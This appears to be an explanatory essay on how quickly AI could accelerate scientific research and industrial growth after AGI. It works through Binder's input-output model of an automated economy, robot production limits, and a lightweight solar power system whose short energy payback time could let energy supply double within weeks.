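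Another way to save time is to run experiments in parallel, even when the result of one determines which to run next. If the first experiment has ten possible results and each calls for a different follow-up, a laboratory could run all ten follow-ups alongside the first experiment and keep only the one it needs. That saves six months but takes 11 experiments instead of two. Running three rounds at once takes 111 experiments. This works well when experiments are cheap, and badly when they need scarce equipment that somebody has to build first. It does not work at all if the second experiment needs a material or an animal that the first one produces.

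The third way AI could shorten research is by replacing slow experiments with simulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to work out the protein structures that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted in one year. AlphaFold is probably the best example of computation replacing slow experiments, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Experiments still give finer detail on some properties that matter for designing drugs. In a field without good measurements, researchers may have to do many of the slow experiments before they can build a simulation to replace the rest.

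### How much AI speeds up science now

AI has made its most dramatic progress in work that doesn't require waiting for anything physical. In September 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports the result of a test meant to depend less on a lucky new idea. Von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a particle physics calculation that seemed out of reach because it required so much computation. Anthropic's Claude did it within a month.

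AI's success on famous problems doesn't mean it speeds up all scientific work. In *Claude-shaped science*, a physicist's account of working with the same AI, Claude, Schwartz (2026) says that academic scientists often find it less useful in their own work than its reputation suggests. Schwartz got further by letting Claude look for problems that suited it. It found links from physics calculations to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. These were often correct but unremarkable until experts steered it toward questions they cared about. Developers of uploading can't choose problems to suit the AI, because they have to solve whatever problems uploading a brain involves.

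Even AI research, the most favorable case, has sped up unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents could complete rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

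Some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes. If agents did 46% of all the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go only about 1.9 times faster. The true figure could be higher because agents also help with tasks they cannot finish alone, or lower because people have to check the results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to fix.

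People still contribute most of the ideas, but perhaps not for long. According to Infobae, the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for much longer. If AI takes over that work, computing power might become the main constraint. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists computing power among the limits that could matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

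In science more broadly, the delay has begun to move from thinking to testing. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI output. The fixed-share calculation would predict such a backlog, because ideas come faster while experiments take as long as before. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats checking the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders.

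AI has helped laboratories much less than offices. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders. In that survey, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork, but only 1% saw it delivering value in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) models the effect of AI doing all the non-physical work in research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in this model, scientific output would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes up about 40% of researchers' time. If physical work took 40% of the time on a single project, AI could speed that project up by at most 2.5-fold. The model's three- to fourfold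 figure is higher, presumably because it measures total output from a fixed budget, so money saved on non-physical work can pay for more laboratory work. With today's AI, the same model gives a 1.4-fold rise in output in chemistry and about a twofold rise in computing and statistics.

Automated laboratories could reduce the physical share too. Google DeepMind and the Polish startup Molecule.one used an automated laboratory to develop a new way of joining carbon atoms in organic molecules, Inc. Russia reports. The AI planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and robots carried them out. Most of the first reactions worked poorly, and chemists had to identify incompatible ingredients and help correct the conditions. The whole project took 31 days, and planning the experiments a hundred times faster would have saved only about half an hour. Still, a month is not long to develop and test a new method,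 so the physical work can be fast when each experiment is quick and robots can run hundreds of them.

Drug trials are at the other extreme. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and in September 2026 gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. AI can help find a drug sooner, but patients still have to take it for long enough to show whether it works.

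Some of the wait for a new medicine comes from procedure rather than biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key US regulatory meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A government in a hurry could remove that sort of delay, but it could not make patients' bodies respond to a medicine any faster.

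### Estimating one technology at a time

Waiting time varies so much between projects that a general estimate of AI's speed-up is a poor guide to any one technology. Epoch AI instead recommends exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out whether and how a technology that does not yet exist could be built. Epoch AI adds to this method an explicit statement of what AI can do.

The analyst starts with a concrete target. Epoch AI's example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The analyst then makes assumptions about the AIs, including what work they can do, how much computing power they need, how fast they think and what machines they can control. For instance, if each AI could replace any remote worker and needed the computing power of one H100, a common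 AI chip, ten million such chips would supply about as many workers as there are human researchers in the world. The analyst uses these assumptions to estimate the time or resources the AIs would need to reach the target, then changes one assumption at a time to see which ones matter. If giving the AIs ten times as many chips hardly changes the date, for example, then thinking is not the main constraint.

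Epoch AI argues that analysts can find a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve, even if they can no more predict its actions than a chess beginner can predict a grandmaster's moves. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop molecular nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. Showing that the expert-level AIs would fail would not show that smarter ones would, but it would clarify which extra abilities are in dispute.

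The method has had some successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of a rocket and used it to show that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen, unlike gunpowder, could propel a rocket fast enough for spaceflight. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke worked out that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and television to nearly the whole world, about 19 years before it happened.

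Denain and Ho admit that they selected these examples to support their case, and that the record might look much worse if all the failed attempts were visible. A fair test would list every serious design from some past period and count how many worked. Even a sound design may never be built, as with the spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions that a team including Freeman Dyson designed in the late 1950s.

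The successes are also better evidence for part of Epoch AI's method than for all of it. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke showed that a technology could work, but the method's last step is to estimate how long it would take to develop. Tsiolkovsky's equation would have been correct no matter when the first rocket reached space.

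## How fast an automated industry could double

Once a design works, the remaining wait depends mainly on how fast industry can build copies. Increasing energy use a thousandfold within a few years would require an economy to grow much faster than any has so far. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has made one of the most detailed estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow, in a 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and a shorter article. The one-year doubling time mentioned earlier comes from this work.

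### Why growth changes when workers can be manufactured

A country that keeps buying machines without adding workers will eventually have machines that nobody runs, and a workforce takes decades to grow. Binder notes that Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of their investment only replaces worn-out equipment.

If robots and computer chips can do all the work, factories can make workers as well as machines. Growth then depends on how long factories, mines, power plants and robots together take to duplicate themselves. Using growth theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating only research might not.

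The Industrial Revolution may be a precedent. Preindustrial economies depended on land for food, fuel and animal feed, and they couldn't make more of it. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research that attributes much of the Industrial Revolution's growth to escaping this constraint. Population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land much more expensive, but rents stayed almost flat because coal and steam power had replaced much of what land used to provide.

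### A two-industry example

A simple model economy has only two industries and needs no people. In the steel mill, each machine makes 4 tons of steel a year. In the machine shop, each machine builds 2 new machines a year and uses 2 tons of steel for each. Any machine can work in either place, and nothing wears out. The owner has 100 machines and has to decide how many to put in each.

| Machines in the mill | Machines in the shop | Steel made (tons a year) | Steel the shop could use (tons a year) | New machines a year |
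|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 320 | 80 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 40 |

If 80 of the 100 machines are in the mill, most of the steel goes unused, and if 80 are in the shop, most of the shop stands idle for lack of steel. An even split wastes nothing, and the 100 machines build another 100 a year, a growth rate of 1.0 a year. Because new machines immediately help build more, the stock doubles in 0.693 years, or a little over eight months.

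The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this best mix, and the growth rate that goes with it, for an economy with any number of industries. A few changes to the example show what the rate depends on:

- If each machine needs a robot operator that takes a quarter as much steel and machine time to build as the machine itself, the rate falls from 1.0 to 0.8.
- If 10% of machines wear out each year, it falls to 0.9.
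- If the owner consumes half of the output, it falls to 0.5.
- If each machine needs a human operator and the population grows 1% a year, it falls to 0.01, however productive the machines are.

### Binder's calculation

The real economy has hundreds of industries, and governments collect most of the necessary data. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percent. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. Binder uses the 398 that the tables also list as products, so that each industry's output can be matched with other industries' purchases.

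He adds data on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. In a balanced economy, the output of every industry then has to cover three uses:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment needed

A computer searches for the highest growth rate at which every industry can meet this condition at once. Nothing is left over for consumers.

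To replace people, Binder adds two more industries, one that builds robots and one that runs data centers. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it works nearly around the clock. At $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. A server costing $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, replaces about 130 workers. The 130-worker figure relies on an estimate that 10^15 operations per second can match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

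In the fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% today, and construction makes up almost 20%, compared with under 5% today. Robot manufacturing and data centers together make up only about 2%, so their costs have little effect in Binder's central case.

The growth rate in the table falls as Binder adds more realistic assumptions. "Emergency" means that plants run day and night, as in a wartime mobilization, with normal stops for maintenance. The last two columns assume that plants never stop. He expects a robot economy to fall between these two cases.

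| Assumptions, each added to those above | Emergency: growth rate a year | Emergency: doubling time | Never stopping: growth rate a year | Never stopping: doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and chips | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
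| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

The result is more sensitive to the cost of labor than Binder's article suggests. Binder writes that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without significantly affecting growth. In the series, that change cuts the emergency growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, lengthening the doubling time from 11 months to 18. In a reply to readers, Binder agreed that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth a lot, but he expected costs to fall quickly.

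#### Reconciling the published figures

Binder has published several other growth rates, which differ from these because they measure different things. One is a maximum of 1.15 a year, or a doubling every seven months. It assumes emergency schedules and no construction delays, and it leaves out equipment and services that only people need, such as offices and payroll departments.

If the same economy stopped burning fossil fuels and ran on current types of solar panels, its maximum growth rate would fall to 0.48 a year, or a doubling every 17 months. Solar panels take so much energy and equipment to build that electricity becomes the slowest sector to expand. Panels designed to be light and short-lived could change this considerably.

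The article also says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That is a growth rate of 0.42 a year, about half the rate with everything reinvested. An economy that both ran on today's solar panels and consumed half its output would grow at about 0.24 a year, taking nearly three years to double and almost 30 years to grow a thousandfold.

#### Faster methods and construction delays

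All these figures assume that industries keep using the methods of 2017, which they chose when labor was expensive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers what would happen if labor became very cheap. The best mix would then include more workers and fewer machines, as in older factories. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better choice than a modern one with five workers and much more machinery. American industry has moved so far toward expensive equipment that the maximum growth rate it could reach with free labor has more than halved since 1947.

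Builders could also make equipment less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so for nearly all of that life the machine's output is negligible next to the economy's. With cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, better management and the best methods from past decades, Binder estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about removing what only human workers need, and less sure how much less durable each kind of equipment could be.

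Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. In an economy with one product,

g = a × e^(−g × L)

where a is the growth rate without delays, L is the delay in years and g is the actual growth rate. If a is 1 and new machines take half a year to start working, g is 0.70. Making the machines four times as productive raises a to 4, but g only to 1.7.

Real delays are often much longer than half a year. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that new power plants typically take several years, high-voltage lines seven to ten years, and large transformers two to four years to arrive. Binder argues that long waits for transformers mostly reflect a queue of orders rather than build time. He also excludes permitting time and assumes that every project matches the fastest comparable one so far, such as Tesla's Shanghai factory, which went up in 168 days. These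 assumptions are reasonable for a physical limit but optimistic as a forecast, since few projects come close to the record.

### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to start growing at these rates. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to reach them without reducing people's present consumption. The output of machinery and metals can double within months because it starts from a low level. Electricity and other utilities take much longer, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment to expand.

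| Time after full automation until utilities reach | Present work schedules, no delays | Emergency schedules, no delays | Emergency schedules, half-year delays, half of output reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's output | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Four times today's output | 6.2 years | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |

Once more than about 70% of output goes to investment, extra money would not speed up growth much, because the limit is how quickly machinery makers can expand. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save at most a few months, since people still use most of them, and much of the rest is housing and other property of little use to a factory.

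Because growth starts slowly in Binder's model, its early results are close to a cautious forecast. In the last column of the table, electricity output reaches about 2.5 times today's level after five years. The Metaculus median for world energy use five years after AGI is 2.3 times today's level. Binder counts from full automation rather than AGI and models only the United States, but the two projections differ far less over the first five years than over the next ten.

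Increasing energy a thousandfold in five years would require much better technology than today's. With present methods, the increase would take about 16 years from full automation, even if each doubling after the second took only 14 months. If those doublings took four to eight months, it would still take 9 to 12 years.

### From human workers to nanotechnology

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect the expansion to go through three stages as technology improves. In the first, AI does the planning and engineering and tells human workers what to do, which they estimate could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the robot factories double about once a year. In the third, molecular machines build copies of themselves, eventually within days or weeks.

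The yearly doubling matches Binder's estimate, but the tenfold increase is harder to reconcile with his data. His figures suggest that running every plant nonstop would only about double output. The best plants in an industry produce roughly 50% more than average ones from the same inputs, so raising every plant to that level would bring the total increase to about threefold. The rest would have to come from new technology or new plants, and Binder finds that electricity alone takes years to double.

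Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves to estimate how quickly robot production would speed up. In many industries, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If a robot costs half as much labor and equipment to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production must double to halve costs:

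| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Electrical and other | 2 to 5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |

These figures give their range of one to five doublings of the robot population for each doubling of its growth rate. Growth takes much longer at the upper end of that range. Suppose again that the doubling time starts at one year and never falls below two weeks. A thousandfold increase takes a little over two years if the growth rate doubles after every doubling of the population, and seven and a half years if it doubles only after every fifth.

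One reader objected that learning curves should depend on who is learning. All the data come from human engineers, and a smarter AI might learn more from each robot it built. However, those engineers usually had years between doublings to run tests and redesign the product. AI would have much less time in an economy that doubled every few months. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

The estimate for nanotechnology relies partly on comparisons with living things. Some bacteria double in less than an hour. Fruit flies are far more complicated, but they grow from egg to adult in about ten days, and a female can lay several hundred eggs. These examples show that physics allows complex objects to reproduce within days. They don't show that something reproducing that quickly could also smelt aluminum or carry electricity across a continent. A factory also has to make far more kinds of things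 than a fly does.

Small machines might speed up growth even without nanotechnology. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that a machine shop at one-fifth scale could double in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run faster at smaller sizes. Such an economy would have to build larger machines before it could make full-size products, and some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, doesn't scale the same way.

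### Tasks that resist automation

All these estimates depend most on the assumption of full automation, which may never be quite true. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that production depends on "weak links", tasks that machines cannot yet do and that hold back everything else. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even with the same improvements in machines. Their rough estimate is that firms have historically automated about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, it would take almost 150 years before only one task in 20 was left to automate.

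Binder expects AGI to do most of this at once, and replies that the last few tasks would slow growth less than people think. If people still had to handle one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. He thinks AI would probably have learned to do the remaining tasks by then.

This is a good argument for the early part of the expansion. But a 20-fold increase is only a little over four doublings, and a thousandfold increase takes ten. With the present workforce, a thousandfold increase would require machines to handle all but one task in 1,000. The freed workers would also have to be in the right places. In his debate with Cotra, Lee pointed out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

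The fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* sorts the work in a self-reproducing economy by what it would take to replace people, to see which tasks might be hard to automate. Doctors, teachers and waiters hardly matter to this economy's growth, because factories can make more factories without them. More than half of the remaining work is either unnecessary without people or could be done remotely. Operating vehicles and other machines accounts for 6%, and inspecting things or reading instruments for 8%. The other 33% requires moving around and using one's hands.

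Half of this manual work is in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit a machine. About a third is outdoors, and the rest is maintenance and repair. Binder guesses that today's robot bodies couldn't do a few percent of all tasks, even with AGI in control. The hardest tasks are those done by touch and out of sight, such as connecting a cable behind a panel, and those that involve floppy materials, such as wiring, which car makers still assemble almost entirely by hand.

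### Tacit knowledge and supply chains

Workers also know many things that aren't in any manual. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. His reason was that thousands of specialists know the right settings for particular machines and what goes wrong without those settings.

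Cotra replied that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge before it is needed, because chip production is so profitable. She added that a sufficiently capable AI could do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error, as the original engineers did. Binder adds that once one AI has acquired a skill, every other copy can have it. These replies are more convincing for chip factories than for the thousands of less profitable suppliers they depend on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work at those suppliers, so her answer depends on how good such robots become.

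Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He finds it much more plausible that AI will make the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces will carry them out, which resembles Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. He thinks this arrangement would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost.

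### The robots that exist now

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly production was growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

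Most buyers want humanoid robots for research or publicity rather than useful work, so the growth in humanoids is less impressive than it looks. To judge how fast production could grow if robots became really useful, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier emergencies. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilization for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Even in an emergency, synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry.

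For humanoids, the main shortage would be reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint. Existing factories could supply enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think annual production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people run the factories and that robots contribute little to building other robots.

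Binder's emergency scenario needs over 20 million robots in about four years. That would require reaching nearly the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, followed by another year of rapid growth. Many of Binder's robots could be simpler than humanoids, though, which would ease the shortage of gears.

For robots, cost and strength are probably smaller obstacles than control. The Chinese company Unitree sells a small humanoid for $13,500, and industrial arms can already lift over two tons. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of manipulation tasks that he considered beyond current robots. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them with simple grippers. Holson has since set harder tasks that no robot has completed.

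Robot hands still fall well short of human ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on about 17,000 touch sensors in the hand, and that today's humanoids have nothing comparable. Binder accepts this but thinks most work doesn't need such good hands. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, can farm, weld and work in construction. This is good evidence that a clever operator can make up for a crude hand, although the rest of the person's body is far more capable than a robot's.

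Demonstrations are also weak evidence of durability. Existing humanoids have mostly shown light household tasks, often with a person controlling them remotely, and Lee worries that robots will keep breaking down. On Binder's numbers, a $30,000 robot that lasted only one week would cost over $1.5 million a year to keep replacing, about six times what its work is worth. It would have to last at least six weeks to cover its price. Most breakdowns would need a repair rather than a new robot, but repair work is among the hardest to automate.

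### Whether the tables describe a robot economy

Binder's data come from an economy that employed people in every industry. He argues that this makes his estimate conservative, since engineers could redesign factories around robots. Similar data for 18 wealthy countries give broadly comparable growth rates, except for Ireland and Britain, where he distrusts the data.

However, the tables describe averages across whole industries, so they may not show a shortage of one crucial product. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips might be one, because only a few very complex factories can make them and new ones take a long time to build. Binder doubted it, since chips make up a small share of all equipment, but he agreed that he could be missing a shortage inside a larger sector. A product's share of total cost is a poor guide to how much a shortage would matter,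 because advanced chips could be 1% of costs and still stop robot production if nobody could make more of them.

The calculation also assumes that an industry can grow many times larger with the same mix of inputs. Leontief's successful steel forecast covered only five years, in an economy whose makeup stayed roughly the same, whereas machinery's share of the economy Binder describes rises 16-fold.

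None of this gives a probability that the expansion will happen. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments against expecting economic growth to speed up about tenfold, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They thought such growth was about as likely as not this century and that high confidence either way was unwarranted.

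Slow adoption is easier to fit into a forecast, because it mostly adds time at the start. Six years ago, Lee saw delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still uncommon. Binder replies that a few years of slow adoption matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is true when forecasting calendar dates, but the delay matters much more when forecasting what happens within five years of AGI. If companies took three years to start building robots in earnest, only two years would be left for growth, and electricity would take longer than that to double even once in Binder's fastest scenario.

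## How fast solar power could rebuild itself

Electricity supply grows slowly in a fossil-free version of Binder's automated economy because solar panels take a long time to generate the energy used to make them. This energy payback time is about a year for today's panels. Binder has designed a solar power system that would need only about ten days. If it worked, and the rest of industry could keep up, energy supply could double every few weeks.

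### Why payback time limits growth

Suppose a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so that it repays its energy in 10 days. A field of 100 such panels produces 1,000 megajoules a day. If all of that goes into making more panels, the field gains 10 panels a day, which is 10% growth. Without energy from somewhere else it can't grow any faster, even if labor, land and machinery cost nothing. In general, a power system that repays its energy in T days can't grow faster than

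r = 1 / T

where r is the growth rate per day. The shortest possible doubling time is therefore 0.693 × T, or about seven days in this example.

The *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, gives an energy payback time of about one year for current systems, which last about 20 years. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports the institute's estimates for the same rooftop system in different countries, which ranged from 161 days in India to 518 days in Canada. Even an economy that ran entirely on panels in India would take at least 111 days to double.

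Panels now need much less material than before, which has shortened the time they take to generate as much energy as it took to make them. According to Fraunhofer ISE, silicon cells contained about 16 grams of silicon per watt of peak output in 2004 and about 2 grams in 2024.

Most published payback times are still too short for estimating growth. They usually credit a panel with all the fuel a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity. An economy that runs on solar power has no such fuel to save, so Binder counts only the electricity.

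He also calculated a payback time for each American industry. This is how long an industry's equipment takes to make enough of the industry's product to replace that equipment and the equipment its suppliers use. The table converts some of his results into days.

| Industry | Payback with today's energy sources | Payback if solar electricity replaces fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30 days | 572 days |
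| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With solar power, electricity takes about 20 times as long to replace itself as machine tools do. That limits the growth rate to 0.64 a year and is the main reason the whole solar-powered economy can grow at only 0.48 a year.

### A power system that only has to last a year

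Most of a solar panel's mass protects it from decades of weather. Low interest rates are one reason firms now choose such durable equipment, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. But durability is worth little in an economy that grows many times larger before its equipment wears out.

Binder therefore designs every part to last one year and makes it as light as he can. He concentrates on weight because there is much less to gain from making materials more efficiently. The energy needed to make a material, its embodied energy, has a minimum that no technology can lower. Iron ore, for example, is iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least a certain amount of energy. Chemists can calculate this minimum, the Gibbs free energy, from standard tables.

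The best iron and aluminum plants use about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Copper is further from its minimum, mostly because producing one tonne requires digging up and crushing about 200 tonnes of rock. Titanium producers still use an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. If every material in Binder's design reached its minimum, the payback time would fall by a factor of three or four, but making a layer a hundred times thinner saves far more.

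His final panel design is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimeter thick, similar to the sheets that farmers lay over soil. Robots would roll it out on the ground and staple it down. It weighs about 100 grams per square meter, compared with more than 10 kilograms for an ordinary glass panel. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures infrared. Each is half a micrometer thick, which is enough to absorb about 99% of the light it can use. Most of the film's embodied energy is in the plastic and in the aluminum oxide coatings that keep water out. Only about 7% is in the perovskite.

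A square meter of film takes 4.08 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it receives about 200 watts, averaged over day and night. Binder assumes that the film converts a quarter of this to electricity and then loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. At that rate, the film takes 102,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

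Getting the electricity to people or factories takes much more energy than making the film. Each hectare of film has copper cables leading to a converter at its center, which raises the voltage. A higher voltage means less current for the same power, so thinner wires can carry it. Binder's converters use silicon switches instead of the silicon carbide an engineer would choose today, because silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an industry that doubles within weeks. Bare aluminum wires on steel towers carry the electricity from the converters at 500,000 volts.

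The system also needs batteries for the night. Binder uses iron-air batteries, which turn an iron compound into metallic iron when they charge and oxidize the iron with air when they discharge. They return about 55% of the electricity put into them, while lithium-ion batteries return 85% to 90%. But lithium-ion batteries take about ten times as much material for the same storage, and the main ingredient of an iron-air battery is iron ore, which costs almost nothing to produce. Supplying one watt through a 12-hour night takes 43,200 joules. Each joule of storage capacity takes about 3.8 joules to build, so the batteries add about two days to the payback time.

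The full system, with batteries and a 1,000-kilometer transmission line, has these energy costs for each watt it delivers:

| Part | Energy to build (megajoules per watt) | Days to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

This calculation includes more film than the 28-hour one because the field has to be larger to make up for losses in the batteries and wires.

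The farther the power has to travel, the longer the system takes to generate the energy used to build it. With batteries but no transmission line, it would take 4.3 days. With a 3,000-kilometer line, it would take 28 days. At 1,000 kilometers, leaving out the batteries increases the time from 10.4 days to 12.3, because a line without batteries carries nothing at night and a very large current at noon. It therefore needs about 2.5 times as much conductor as a line that carries the same power steadily.

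### Adding delays and factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double every 7.2 days, but only if panels began working as soon as the energy to make them was used. In practice, smelters use energy days before the metal reaches a solar field. The earlier equation for construction delays applies here, with 1 / T as the growth rate without delays. Binder estimates an average delay of 2.4 days if all the factories are next to each other and nothing is stored between steps. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but these metals account for only about 4% of the energy. Most of the delay comes from installing equipment and waiting for sunrise, since a field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. The delay raises the shortest doubling time from 7.2 days to about 8.7.

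Factories add more, because smelters, machine shops and chip plants also take energy to build. For each type of plant, Binder calculates a break-even time, the number of days it must run before its output embodies as much energy as the plant does. An aluminum smelting cell, for instance, takes about 2.6 terajoules to build and its output over a year embodies about 62 terajoules, so it breaks even in about 16 days.

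The energy used to build a smelting cell hardly matters when industry grows slowly, because it is spread over the cell's long working life, but fast growth means that a large share of the cells are always new. At 5% growth a day, builders have to add five new cells each day for every hundred in use. Building a cell takes as much energy as goes into 16 days of its output, so those five add 80% (0.05 × 16) to the energy needed to make aluminum.

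More generally, suppose one step in making the system contributes Tᵢ days to the payback time and uses plants with a break-even time of bᵢ days. At growth rate r, the plants raise that contribution to

Tᵢ × (1 + r × bᵢ)

Adding up all the steps gives a total payback time of T + C × r, where T is the original 10.4 days and C is the sum of every Tᵢ × bᵢ. For the 1,000-kilometer system with batteries, C is 154 days squared. Aluminum smelting and the fabrication of transmission towers make up almost half of it. The growth rate is still one divided by the payback time, so

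r = 1 / (T + C × r)

which rearranges to

C × r² + T × r = 1

This is a quadratic equation, and its positive solution is

r = (−T + √(T² + 4C)) / (2C) = (−10.4 + √(108 + 616)) / 308 ≈ 0.054 a day

The system can therefore double in about 13 days. Including the factories has raised the effective payback time from 10.4 days to almost 19.

This calculation leaves out supply-chain delays and the time needed to build factories. Binder expects most plants to take two or three weeks to build, and up to five weeks for aluminum smelters and other very hot plants, which would crack if they warmed up too quickly. With both included, the shortest doubling time becomes 16 days.

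| Design | Payback time, without factories | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the spot, no batteries | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On the spot, with batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
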